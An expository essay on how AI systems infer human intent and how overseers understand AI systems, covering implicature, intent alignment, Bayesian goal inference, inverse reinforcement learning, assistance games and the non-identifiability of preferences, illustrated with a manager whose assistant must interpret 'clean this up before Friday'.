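# Mutual understanding between human overseers and AI systems, and the limits of inferring intent

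## What would it take for an overseer and an AI system to understand each other?

For a person and an AI system to understand each other, the system has to work out what the person wants from what she says and does, and the person has to know enough about the system to tell what it is doing and why. Both matter most to overseers, the people who direct an AI system, judge its work, or can correct or stop it. Researchers in machine learning, psychology and the philosophy of language all study parts of this problem, but they often use the words "intent", "preference" and "understanding" in different senses.

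For a year, an AI assistant has drafted a manager's reports and maintained the folder she shares with her team. It has a record of every edit she made in that time, and she often cuts paragraphs. On Tuesday, with the draft of a quarterly report open, she writes to it, "clean this up before Friday".

She may want the typos and uneven headings fixed, or she may want the report shorter, since she usually shortens it herself. If it goes to a client on Friday, she may want the assistant to remove passages that outsiders should not see. Or "this" may mean the folder of forty old drafts, which she may want sorted, archived, or deleted. If the assistant fixes headings when she wanted fewer pages, she loses a few minutes, but if it deletes drafts she wanted sorted, she may never get them back. Her message is underspecified because it leaves open a choice that matters to her.

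### What she wrote, what she meant, what she likes, what is good for her

The instruction is the five words she typed. Her intent is what she wants to bring about by typing them, including the limits she left unsaid. Suppose she wants a report that the client can read in ten minutes, with every figure intact and the folder left alone, none of which is in the message. A preference is a ranking of outcomes, and it can outlast any one intent. She already preferred short reports to long ones before Tuesday, and she probably still will next month. Her considered interest is what she would want if she knew the facts and had time to think, or what would in fact be good for her.

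A person's intention in a particular case can easily differ from her general preferences, and both can differ from what she will later wish she had done. A client who generally prefers short reports may ask for the full analysis on Friday, and an assistant that went by her habits would cut what she needs. Or suppose she always removes the paragraph that explains how uncertain the sales forecast is. She intends to cut it and prefers reports without it, but she will rely on the forecast, and when it fails she will wish she had kept the warning.

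In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguished six things an AI system could follow: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences (those a person's behaviour shows), informed preferences (those she would have if rational and informed), interest or well-being, and moral values. A system that follows instructions literally can give people what they asked for but not what they wanted, as happened to King Midas with his golden touch. To follow intentions, a system has to understand the culture and practices that give words their implied meaning, and a person can also intend something foolish or harmful. Revealed preferences carry information only about choices people actually face, so a year of edits in ordinary weeks gives the assistant little evidence of what a person would want during an audit. Using informed preferences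 means correcting the observed ones, and someone has to decide how. Gabriel separates informed preferences from interest because a fully informed, rational person can still want what harms her.

The review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) found values, goals and preferences used interchangeably throughout the literature it surveyed. This matters because a system trained on the manager's edits learns, at best, something about her preferences. If its developers then report that it has learned what she intends, they are claiming much more than the edits can support. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes current alignment work as relying heavily on preferences, for example by giving users what their clicks suggest they want. It warns that such preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive (shaped by what a person has learned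 to settle for).

Developers do try to specify how their models should interpret requests. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes a user's immediate desires, final goals and "background desiderata", meaning standards the user would not think to mention. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may well want several to choose from, and someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want the argument rewritten. The manager's case is harder than either, because her message could plausibly refer to different objects and acting on one of those readings would be irreversible.

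### Predicting her and understanding her

A year of records might let the assistant forecast her edits very well. Whether it would then understand her depends on what it bases those forecasts on. Three technical terms help explain this.

A policy describes what an agent does in every situation. The manager's policy would be an impossibly long table of what she would do with every draft on every day. A reward function is a numerical stand-in for what an agent wants that gives each action or outcome a value, perhaps a small gain for each page removed and a large loss for each missing figure. A user model is whatever the system has stored or learned about one particular person, from a written note ("likes short reports") to a pattern spread through the weights of a neural network. An accurate policy is enough to predict what the manager will do, while a reward function is an attempt to capture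 the reason behind the policy, and estimating one from behaviour has its own mathematical methods. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that a reward function can encode any of the targets on Gabriel's list. A learned one may therefore represent the manager's momentary wish or her long-run good, and its values don't show which.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that understanding something takes more than being able to predict it, and that the predictions have to follow from an underlying model of the thing. It contrasts Tycho Brahe with Johannes Kepler. Brahe's records let him say where Mars had been and, by interpolation, where it would be next. Kepler derived the same positions from elliptical orbits and three laws of planetary motion. Having such a model doesn't require being able to put it into words. An athlete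 who reliably catches a ball understands something about trajectories without knowing any physics.

Like Brahe, the assistant could know a pattern without knowing the reason for it. Suppose it correctly forecasts, for fifty weeks in a row, that the overseer will cut the third paragraph of a weekly report. She made the cuts because her director disliked long reports, and the director left last month. An assistant that had learned only the pattern would get the next report wrong and need several more before its forecasts recovered. One that had also represented the reason could revise its forecasts as soon as it learned that the director had left.

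*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) distinguishes less sharply between prediction and understanding. It defines understanding as having a structure-sensitive mental model that helps to predict and compress the data of some domain, and treats accurate prediction of new data as the most direct evidence of such a model. Both accounts require a structured model, but they differ on how strongly successful prediction shows that one exists. For an overseer, that depends on which predictions someone has tested. Correct forecasts over fifty ordinary weeks are weak evidence, and a correct forecast in the first week under a new director is much stronger.

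Recent work in psychology has started with prediction and turned to explanation afterwards. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes Centaur, a language model that Binz and colleagues trained on data from psychological experiments. Centaur matched human behaviour better than existing cognitive models did, including on some tasks absent from its training data. Researchers then built interpretable models in a separate step, refining a simple model of one task until it predicted nearly as well as Centaur. They needed this step because Centaur predicted people's behaviour very well but did not by itself explain it.

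Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues (2025) take a stricter view in *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI*. Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend, and language models now do well on many laboratory tests of it. Yin and colleagues argue that these scores show only behavioural prediction, because human theory of mind grows out of embodied experience that a model lacks. They may be right about minds, but oversight does not require that kind of experience. The manager can leave open whether the assistant has anything like her experience, as long as it represents what she wants well enough to get unfamiliar cases right.

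### The other direction

The manager also has to understand the assistant, and again, predicting its behaviour accurately doesn't guarantee that she does. Popowski et al. (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, had 1,250 people predict what various algorithms would do and compared each person's idea of the algorithm's objective with the real one. Those whose idea matched completely predicted with 97.5% accuracy on average, but only 11% of participants had an idea that matched highly or completely. Another 8% reached 80% accuracy or better with an idea that had little or nothing to do with the true objective. An overseer in their position couldn't tell from her experience so far that she had misunderstood the system.

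Oversight needs understanding in both directions. Even when an AI assistant understands its manager, she cannot tell a good reading of her wishes from a lucky guess, or from a report written to win her approval, unless she also understands the assistant. If she understands the assistant but it does not understand her, she can foresee its mistakes, but she has to spell out every limit in advance, and at some point it is quicker to do the work herself.

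Some evidence suggests that people's understanding of the AI system matters more than the system's understanding of them. Yin and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people and language-model agents worked on a real-time task in a shared workspace. Giving the agent a theory-of-mind capability made no significant difference to team performance, but improving people's understanding of the agent did matter. Two-way communication sometimes lowered performance, and participants reported a heavier mental workload. These results don't show that the system can do without understanding the person, because an agent has little to infer in a shared task with a visible goal. It has much more to infer from a message like the manager's.

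### How people mean more than they say

Between people, a message like hers usually works, and *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) gives the classic account of why. Grice, a philosopher of language, separates what a speaker says from what she implicates, or conveys without saying. A man standing by a stalled car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by has not said that the garage is open and sells petrol, but his remark would be irrelevant unless he thought it might be. On Grice's account, people in conversation presume cooperation and expect each other to be informative enough, truthful, relevant and clear. He sets out these expectations as maxims. When a remark seems to fall short of them, the hearer looks for something the speaker must think if she is still cooperating. If she could expect him to work it out, he takes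 it as part of what she meant. This is a conversational implicature, and the speaker can cancel it by adding a clause such as "though it's probably shut". Later theorists have revised the account, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on implicature describes rival theories that replace Grice's maxims with a single principle of communicative efficiency.

The manager would have no reason to mention Friday unless it was relevant to the job. If the client meeting is on Friday, "this" is probably the report. But Grice adds that the hearer relies on context and background knowledge that both sides have, and that both know or assume they share. This is called common ground, and it matters a great deal for machines. Suppose the assistant can read the manager's calendar and she has forgotten that it can. Both then have a record of the meeting, but she isn't counting on the assistant to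 use it. Or suppose auditors will open the folder on Friday, and she mentioned this to a colleague in the corridor. She may write as though everyone knew, even though the assistant has no record of it.

Grice also noticed that an implicature can be indeterminate. Several explanations may each make sense of a remark, and the speaker then implicates the whole list of alternatives, which may be open-ended. Some of the manager's messages will be like that. She had something in mind about neatness and Friday, but no exact proposition that an assistant could recover.

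### Trying to do what someone wants

In AI safety, the best-known definition of alignment based on a person's wants comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Later writers call this intent alignment. The definition covers the system's motives but not its knowledge, so a system can meet it and still badly misunderstand its overseer. In Christiano's example, a system that buys apples for someone who actually prefers oranges is aligned, because it was trying to give him what he wanted. By the same reasoning, an assistant that deletes forty drafts because its best estimate is that the manager wants them gone is aligned with her. Christiano accepts this and says that knowing more about H would make the assistant better at its job without making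 it more aligned.

The definition also depends on the phrase "what H wants", which Christiano himself calls even more problematic than "trying". Critics argue that people, and organisations even more so, have conflicting urges and no single settled long-term intent for a system to align with. They add that every instruction contains ambiguities, and so does every answer to a request for clarification. To resolve these consistently, the system would have to settle trade-offs its overseers never considered, which seems to require a model of what they would endorse after long reflection. If this argument is right, intent alignment either becomes alignment with a person's idealised values or fails in hard cases.

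The usual reply is to shorten the time span. In *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion*, Seth Herd defends a narrower target, "personal intent alignment", under which a system follows the short-term wants or instructions of particular people. The manager has no settled intent about how her department should write reports in ten years, but she does have one for Friday. A system that serves her short-term intent doesn't have to get her deeper values right the first time, because she can correct it as they go. Herd concedes a major drawback, which is that fallible and selfish people stay in charge of powerful systems. One commenter on the post objected that the boundary is artificial, because the better a system gets at doing what a person means, the closer it comes to serving her deep, implicit values.

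Herd's reply works for many everyday requests, including, for the most part, the manager's. But short-term intent has gaps too. Gabriel draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who sees intentions as parts of larger plans that people leave partial and fill in as they go. On Tuesday the manager may not have decided anything about the appendix. If so, the assistant can't infer her decision from any number of past edits, because she hasn't made one. It can ask her or pick an option she can easily undo.

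### Four places where it can go wrong

The first possible problem is missing evidence, which better reasoning over the same records would not fix. For example, the news about the auditors may never have reached the assistant, or a year of edits to reports may contain nothing about how she treats folders.

The assistant can draw the wrong inference from accurate evidence, because it has to assume something about how her wants produce her behaviour. If it treats every cut as a considered judgement, when she made half of them late at night to get under a page limit, it will misjudge what she wants.

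In conversation, the overseer and the assistant are each supposed to check that the other has understood. For example, the assistant replies "Done, all cleaned up", meaning the headings, but the overseer thinks it means the folder and thanks it. Neither has a reason to look further, and research on conversation suggests that such mismatches can easily go unnoticed.

The last step is the action. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, distinguishes misreadings of a task from "execution errors", in which the assistant understands the task but makes a mistake in carrying it out. For example, the assistant might know that she wants the old drafts archived but overwrite two of them in the process. It might also understand her correctly but exceed its authorization, the range of actions she has permitted outright or by clear implication. She may want the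 folder tidy, for instance, but never have agreed to let the assistant remove her colleagues' files.

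## How does a machine infer what a person wants?

Before the assistant edits the quarterly report, it can look at the changes the manager has already made to the draft. If she has cut a paragraph, the cut is evidence of her intent, and that evidence is stronger the less likely she would have been to make the cut if she had wanted something else. Most formal methods of intent inference, which means estimating a person's intent from their words, actions and circumstances, are based on comparing how likely the person's behavior would be under different intents.

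### Planning run backwards

Goal inference reverses planning: instead of working out which actions would reach a goal, it works out which goal would have produced the observed actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, proposed that people read each other this way, by assuming that others tend to act rationally towards their goals, given the constraints around them. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, then tested several such models in two experiments, on goals that people inferred during an action and on goals they inferred afterwards.

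To do the same, a machine lists some candidate goals and gives each a prior, which is how probable the goal seemed before the person acted. For each goal it works out how likely the observed action would be if that were the goal. Bayes' rule multiplies the two numbers and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To fill in P(action | goal), the machine needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how a person's wants produce her behaviour. If it assumed that the manager always takes the best action for her goal, one slip of hers would rule out her true goal for good. The most common model therefore leaves room for slips:

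P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action under that goal)

Researchers call this the Boltzmann model, or noisy rationality. The value measures how well the action serves the goal. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), for example, uses the negative of the cost of reaching the goal through that action, so quicker routes are more probable. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. When β is zero, she acts at random regardless of her goal, and when it is large, she almost always takes the best action.

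Suppose the assistant is considering two goals, "short report" and "thorough report", each with a prior of 0.5. Cutting a paragraph has value 1 under "short report" and 0 under "thorough report", keeping it has the reverse values, and β is 2. If she wants a short report, cutting gets a weight of exp(2), about 7.39, and keeping gets exp(0), or 1, so she would cut with probability 7.39/8.39, or 0.88. If she wants a thorough report, she would cut with probability 0.12. Since the priors are equal, one cut raises the probability of "short report" to 0.88. A second cut multiplies the odds by 7.39 again, which makes them about 55 to 1 and raises the probability to 0.98.

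That figure depends heavily on numbers the assistant assumed. With β at 0.5, the same two cuts give only 0.73, and with β at 5, a single cut gives more than 0.99. With β back at 2, if "short report" starts at 0.1 because it is audit season, one cut raises its probability to 0.45 and a second raises it to 0.86. The calculation also treats the two cuts as independent once the goal is fixed. If she removed both paragraphs because they relied on the same outdated spreadsheet, the assistant has counted one piece of evidence twice.

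The Boltzmann model also treats error crudely. In it, people know the value of every action and then choose noisily, whereas real people plan a little, act, and plan again. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people this way. Its method inferred goals accurately even from attempts that failed or doubled back, and on these it outperformed baselines from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) adds a small probability that a person carries out a different action from the one she intended. If the manager cuts a paragraph and pastes it back a minute later, the two actions cancel in the Boltzmann calculation, and the assistant's estimate returns to 0.5. A model of limited planning can treat them as the actions of someone who wants a short report but has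 found that the argument fails without that paragraph.

Updating cannot make a goal more likely if it is missing from the list. If the manager cut the paragraphs because they named a customer, but the assistant considers only two other goals, it will still become 98% sure that she wants a short report. Adding candidates takes more computing time, since the machine has to simulate a person's plans for each goal separately. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) uses the observed actions to generate possible goals. In its example, someone stacks lettered blocks to spell an unknown word. When the block "i" goes on top of "n", the program proposes "pink", then uses Bayesian updating to test its proposals against later moves.

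### From goals to reward functions

"Short report" describes what the manager wants only coarsely. A reward function can record the trade-offs that this description leaves out. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the machine learns behaviour that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from behaviour.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of reward functions under which an observed policy would be optimal. The set is large and even includes the function that assigns zero reward to everything, because every policy is optimal under it. To choose among these functions, Ng and Russell looked for one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. This rule selects a reward function but doesn't establish that it is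 the person's own.

A machine can sometimes match a person's performance without learning what the person wants. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. A learner whose behaviour has the same feature totals as the expert's therefore earns the same reward, whatever the weights are. The paper's algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert even if it never recovers the expert's reward function. A machine could use this method to drive like a taxi driver, but it might not learn why the driver avoids a particular bridge.

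Matching feature totals still doesn't determine which behaviour to predict, because many mixtures of behaviour have the same totals. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) chose the probability distribution that matches the totals and otherwise favours no path over another. Under this distribution, the probability of a path is proportional to exp(reward of the path). This is the Boltzmann model applied to whole paths instead of single choices, which can change its predictions. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. A model applied turn by turn gives the separate route a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each, whereas the maximum-entropy model gives each route a third.

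Ziebart and his co-authors tested the method on records of more than 100,000 miles driven over twelve weeks by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described routes by features such as road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. They learned how much weight to give each feature from a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the remaining 7,403 from their start and end points. On average, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72% for a model that picked the fastest route. It matched at least 90% of the distance on 53% of trips, compared with 43% for the fastest-route model. The drivers' behaviour revealed preferences beyond speed, but the gain over picking the fastest route was modest, and the program was given each destination. It also learned a single set of weights for all the drivers, so it did not model any individual driver's preferences.

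Later versions extended the method to settings where an action's outcome depends partly on chance. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) described this extension as the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning at the time.

### When she knows the machine is watching

In all these methods, the machine observes the person from outside. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two problems with this. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts her reward function will seek coffee for itself instead of bringing her some. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximising her reward. The second problem, which is harder to fix, is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes she acts efficiently, as if alone,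 and an efficient demonstration is often a poor lesson. Someone teaching a newcomer to make coffee would slow down, explain the steps and point out where the spare beans are.

An assistance game has two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter that only the human knows. The robot starts with a prior over that parameter and updates it as the human acts. Because they share the reward, the robot does better by learning what she wants and she does better by teaching it, so nobody has to program either behaviour as a separate aim.

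The paper illustrates this with office supplies. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that assumes she is doing this infers that she prefers staples and makes 90, worth 45.9 to her. If she gives up 0.02 and makes one of each, the robot infers that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, a gain of 4.1.

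A literal demonstrator does what is best for the task without considering what the robot will conclude, whereas a teaching demonstrator accepts a small loss on the task to help the robot understand what she wants. In the office-supplies game, a literal demonstrator makes one of each item only if she values the two exactly equally, while a teaching demonstrator does so whenever a paperclip's value to her is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55).

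Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues also simulated demonstrators who steered a robot around a grid with rewarding areas. In their example, the literal demonstrator went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond that area's location. The teaching demonstrator visited both good areas. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot lost less reward after teaching demonstrations than after literal ones. The researchers then varied how rational the robot expected its demonstrator to be, which β controls in the manager's case, and losses were smallest at an intermediate setting. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that expects perfection cannot distinguish between the many reward functions that share a best path.

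The demonstrators were algorithms, so the experiment shows that good teaching helps, but not that people teach this way. The mathematics also assumes that the two players can agree on their strategies in advance, which the paper calls infeasible in reality. This kind of teaching depends on predicting what the observer will infer, and a machine can do that too. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) uses goal inference within a program that chooses how animated characters move, so that viewers will see, for example, that one is helping another.

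### Reading an action as a signal

If a person chooses her actions partly to inform the machine, the machine should take that into account when it interprets them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses a small building task to show how much difference this can make. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, the person first. She wants either a tall shape, which needs one block on top and one at the side in either order, or a low shape, which needs both at the side. The robot doesn't know which shape she wants.

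A robot might assume that the person builds as if she were alone. On that assumption, she must place her block at the side if she wants the low shape, and will do so half the time if she wants the tall one. A block at the side therefore only doubles the odds on the low shape. If the robot began with a probability of 0.2 for the low shape, it raises that to 0.33, which is still below half, so it puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. A person who wants the low shape has no move that gets it, because placing her own block on top would have spoiled it immediately. This happens whenever the robot's prior for the low shape is under one third. Assuming that she is more rational doesn't help, because a side block is a perfectly good move towards either shape.

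The robot could instead assume that she chose her move with its response in mind. If she wanted the tall shape, a block on top would be the safer choice, because it rules out the low shape even for a robot that takes her literally. A block at the side would leave some chance that the robot adds another one there. A side block therefore suggests she wants the low shape, and if both players are ideally rational, the robot's probability for that shape goes to 1. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the human's role pedagogic and the robot's pragmatic. They prove that a single round of such reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy, provided that every goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by sending it.

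Lazarski and Fernández Fisac checked the result by computation on the block example, without human participants. The result is weakest when the person isn't signalling. Someone who wants the tall shape but isn't thinking about the robot will place her block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot will then build the wrong thing. With a prior of 0.8 on the tall shape, she would get what she wants 60% of the time from the pragmatic robot and 80% from the literal one. A person who does signal would always succeed with the pragmatic robot. They acknowledge earlier criticism that pragmatic robots depend on the human intending to teach, but answer that such a robot is still more responsive to her actions, which gives her more control over the outcome. This helps someone who has learned the convention, but a new user may not know that there is one. Likewise, the manager may have cut two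 paragraphs on page one to show what she wants done to the rest, or she may only have finished editing that page.

### What she could have said instead

Researchers on language had already formalized this kind of reasoning. Grice explained informally how a hearer gets from what a speaker says to what she means, and in 2012 Michael Frank and Noah Goodman expressed that inference mathematically in what became known as the rational speech act model. The model starts with an imaginary listener who takes words literally. A speaker chooses her words according to how well they would lead that listener to her meaning. The actual listener then uses Bayes' rule to work back from the words to the meaning, as the assistant worked back from the cuts to the goal.

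Suppose the manager's folder holds a short report, a short memo and a long report, and she writes, "send the client the short one". For simplicity, assume she can choose only from the descriptions "short", "long", "report" and "memo". Taken literally, "short" fits the short report and the memo equally well, but "memo" fits only the memo. In the simplest version of the model, she chooses each word in proportion to the chance that a literal listener would pick the right document. If she meant the memo, she would therefore say "memo" two times in three and "short" one time in three. If she meant the short report, she would say "short" and "report" equally often, because each also fits one other document. A listener who initially considers all three documents equally likely compares the one-half chance of her saying "short" for the short report with the one-third chance for the memo, and assigns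 a probability of 0.6 to the short report.

Frank and Goodman tested the model with coloured shapes. They asked people to bet on which shape a speaker meant, and measured separately how likely people thought each shape was to come up at all. The bets closely followed the model's predictions, but each choice involved only three objects and a handful of words. To apply the model to "clean this up before Friday", someone would have to list everything the manager might have meant and everything she might have written instead.

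### Ten to the power of 400 houses

Earlier assistance games were also limited, with fewer than twenty possible goals each. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house together in the video game Minecraft, but only the person can see the blueprint. Both gain a point for each correct block and lose one for each wrong block.

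Because no program can list that many goals, AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict, from everything that has happened so far, which type of block belongs at each position on the site. The network also predicts what the person will do next. A search procedure uses both predictions to try out sequences of actions and pick a good one. The researchers had first tried a standard reinforcement learning method, which had to learn both to predict the house and to act on that prediction from the same noisy score. That assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong.

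The assistant also needed a simulated human to train with, and the Boltzmann model did badly in that role. Laidlaw and colleagues measured how well several simulated humans predicted the actions of real players, on a scale where lower is better. One trained to approximate Boltzmann rationality scored about 12, and a stronger planner scored just under 7. Models that imitated recordings of five real players scored about 2, but they built too slowly because their small errors added up. The researchers chose a model that starts from imitation and uses planning to steer towards the goal. Working alone for ten minutes, it finished 75% of a house on average, compared with 80% for real people.

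Sixteen people built a house under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. They didn't know which helper they had. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants especially liked how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the person broke a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

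This is good evidence that a machine can infer goals without a list of them, at least for houses. The study was small, and every participant had a complete blueprint, so the assistant had a definite intent to discover. The manager has no blueprint of her finished report, and nobody can score each change to it as plainly right or wrong.

### How language models do it

An assistant built on a language model handles her message without listing any goals at all. In its first stage of training, known as pretraining, a language model learns to predict how text continues. People wrote much of that text for a purpose, and they often wrote it in reply to someone else's request. A model predicts such replies better if it picks up on what the person asking was after. In principle, a perfect predictor would behave as though it followed this formula:

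P(reply | request) = the sum over all goals of P(reply | goal, request) × P(goal | request)

The last term is again a belief about goals, although no programmer wrote the goals down. The formula describes ideal prediction, but it doesn't establish that any real network computes the sum.

Pretraining supplies the prior, which reflects what people have meant by similar words in similar settings. Next to an open document, "clean this up" usually means fixing the prose, so that is the likely default. Developers then adjust the default by training the model on example responses written by people, and often by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which favours responses that human raters prefer. None of this training includes information about this manager. Her year of edits can affect the reply only if someone includes them in the model's input or trains the model on them.

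An assistant that predicts a person's next action well may still be little help, because a helper often has to do something the person was not about to do herself, such as digging out the foundation while she starts on the walls. In a Minecraft counterpart of pretraining, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a network to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 simulated building sessions with the blueprints removed. When they used the network as an assistant that acted only when it was confident of its prediction, it built about 2% of the house. AssistanceZero built about 26% with the same simulated human.

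Laidlaw and colleagues similarly argue that human feedback on one response at a time gives a model little incentive to stay uncertain about the person's goal or ask what she meant, and may reward responses that only look helpful. They suggest training language models in assistance games instead. The model would help a simulated user with a hidden task over a whole conversation, and a second model that knew the task would judge whether it was completed. The paper only sketches this idea, and its experiments did not include a full version of human feedback for comparison.

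Another option is to use a language model to interpret the language and explicit Bayesian inference to infer the goals. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* translates a written description of a scene into a formal planning problem, then uses the Boltzmann model to calculate the exact probability of each goal. An overseer could inspect the list of goals, the priors and β, and object to any of them, which she cannot do when a language model goes straight from her message to an edited report. But someone first has to define the possible actions and their costs, which is far easier when a character is walking across a grid than when a manager wants her report cleaned up.

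## Why can complete knowledge of someone's behaviour leave their intent undetermined?

To infer the manager's wants from her cuts, the assistant had to assume something about how those wants produce her behaviour. Watching her for longer would not remove the need for such an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even a record of everything she would do in every situation she could face would not reveal her wants by itself.

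### One set of edits, five explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer everything that behaviour could supply. It knows the person's whole policy and how her environment responds to her actions. It can already predict whatever she will do, so further watching would teach it nothing. They then describe the person as a pair. One half is her reward function, and the other is her planner, the process that turns what she wants into what she does. The planner contains her skill as well as her biases and bad habits. A pair fits her if running the planner on the reward function produces her policy:

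planner(reward function) = policy

The observer knows the right-hand side and has to find both terms on the left, like someone who knows that two numbers add up to ten and has to name them. Every possible reward function belongs to some pair that fits, because it can be combined with a planner that ignores it and always produces her policy.

Suppose the manager's policy for the quarterly report has only three entries: she cuts the background section, cuts the paragraph warning that the sales forecast is uncertain, and leaves the figures alone. A colleague would probably say that she wants a short report that keeps the warning and the figures, and that she cuts the warning by mistake because she edits in a hurry. The first row below gives that explanation. The other four rows follow Armstrong and Mindermann's constructions and produce exactly the same edits.

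| What she wants | How she acts on it | What an assistant serving those wants would do |
|---|---|---|
| A short report with its warning and figures | Fairly well, but she drops the warning when hurried | Cut the background, keep the warning and figures |
| Nothing: every outcome is worth 0 | She makes these three edits whatever she wants | Anything, since no outcome is better than another |
| To make exactly these edits: each is worth 1, anything else 0 | She always takes the action with the highest immediate value | Make the same edits, including the mistake |
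| To avoid exactly these edits: each is worth −1, anything else 0 | She always takes the action with the lowest immediate value | Keep the background and warning, cut the figures |
| A long report without its warning or figures | She works against her own wants as well as the first manager works for hers, with the same slip | Keep the background, cut the warning and figures |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the planner in the second row indifferent, the one in the third greedy and the one in the fourth anti-greedy. The pairs in these three rows are degenerate because they only restate her policy as a habit, a wish or an aversion. The last row negates both halves of the colleague's explanation, and the two minus signs cancel, just as (−2) × (−3) equals 2 × 3.

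All five explanations predict her edits equally well, now and in any future situation. They differ only in what they imply would help her. The ambiguity Ng and Russell found is milder, because an observer who knows a person is rational can reduce it by watching her in enough different environments. When the observer doesn't know how rational she is, new environments may not help, because each explanation can account for whatever she does there.

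The gap also shows up in Bayes' rule, which needs the probability of her behaviour under each reward function:

P(policy | reward) = the sum over all planners of P(policy | reward, planner) × P(planner)

The last term is the probability of each planner before the policy is taken into account. The formula can't be evaluated without it, and the policy doesn't provide it. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

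### Why the simplest explanation is no better

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference doesn't solve the problem of inferring intent, even though the colleague's explanation seems simple and the others seem contrived.

They measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. For any pair that fits the manager, running the planner on the reward function reproduces her policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. But each degenerate pair adds only a line or two of code to the policy. The greedy pair, for example, adds an instruction to score 1 for whatever the policy would do and an instruction to pick the highest score. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.

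Armstrong and Mindermann prove this result only for "reasonable" programming languages, in which steps such as running a planner, finding a maximum or reversing a sign take little code. They need this restriction because the length of a program depends on the language, and someone could design a language in which the colleague's explanation takes a single character and every other explanation takes pages. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition, but there is no agreed general definition of a reasonable language.

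Given such a language, they prove that the three degenerate pairs have close to the lowest possible complexity, and that any pair that fits has nearly the same complexity as its negated twin. They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is substantially more complex than the degenerate ones, and support this with informal arguments. One is that a full account of a person has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would have to reproduce such details. Another argument is that people disagree about what is rational, so a sensible account of the manager also contains information about whoever is judging her. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and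 irrationalities*, cite the 2017 paper as having demonstrated that values and irrationalities together are strictly more complex than behaviour, but for the sensible explanation the 2017 paper contains only informal arguments for this.

Simplicity fails to single out the right explanation whether or not the conjecture is true. Even if the colleague's explanation were the shortest, its negated version would be only a few symbols longer. A prior that halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of code would barely favour the shorter one, even though the two lead to opposite actions.

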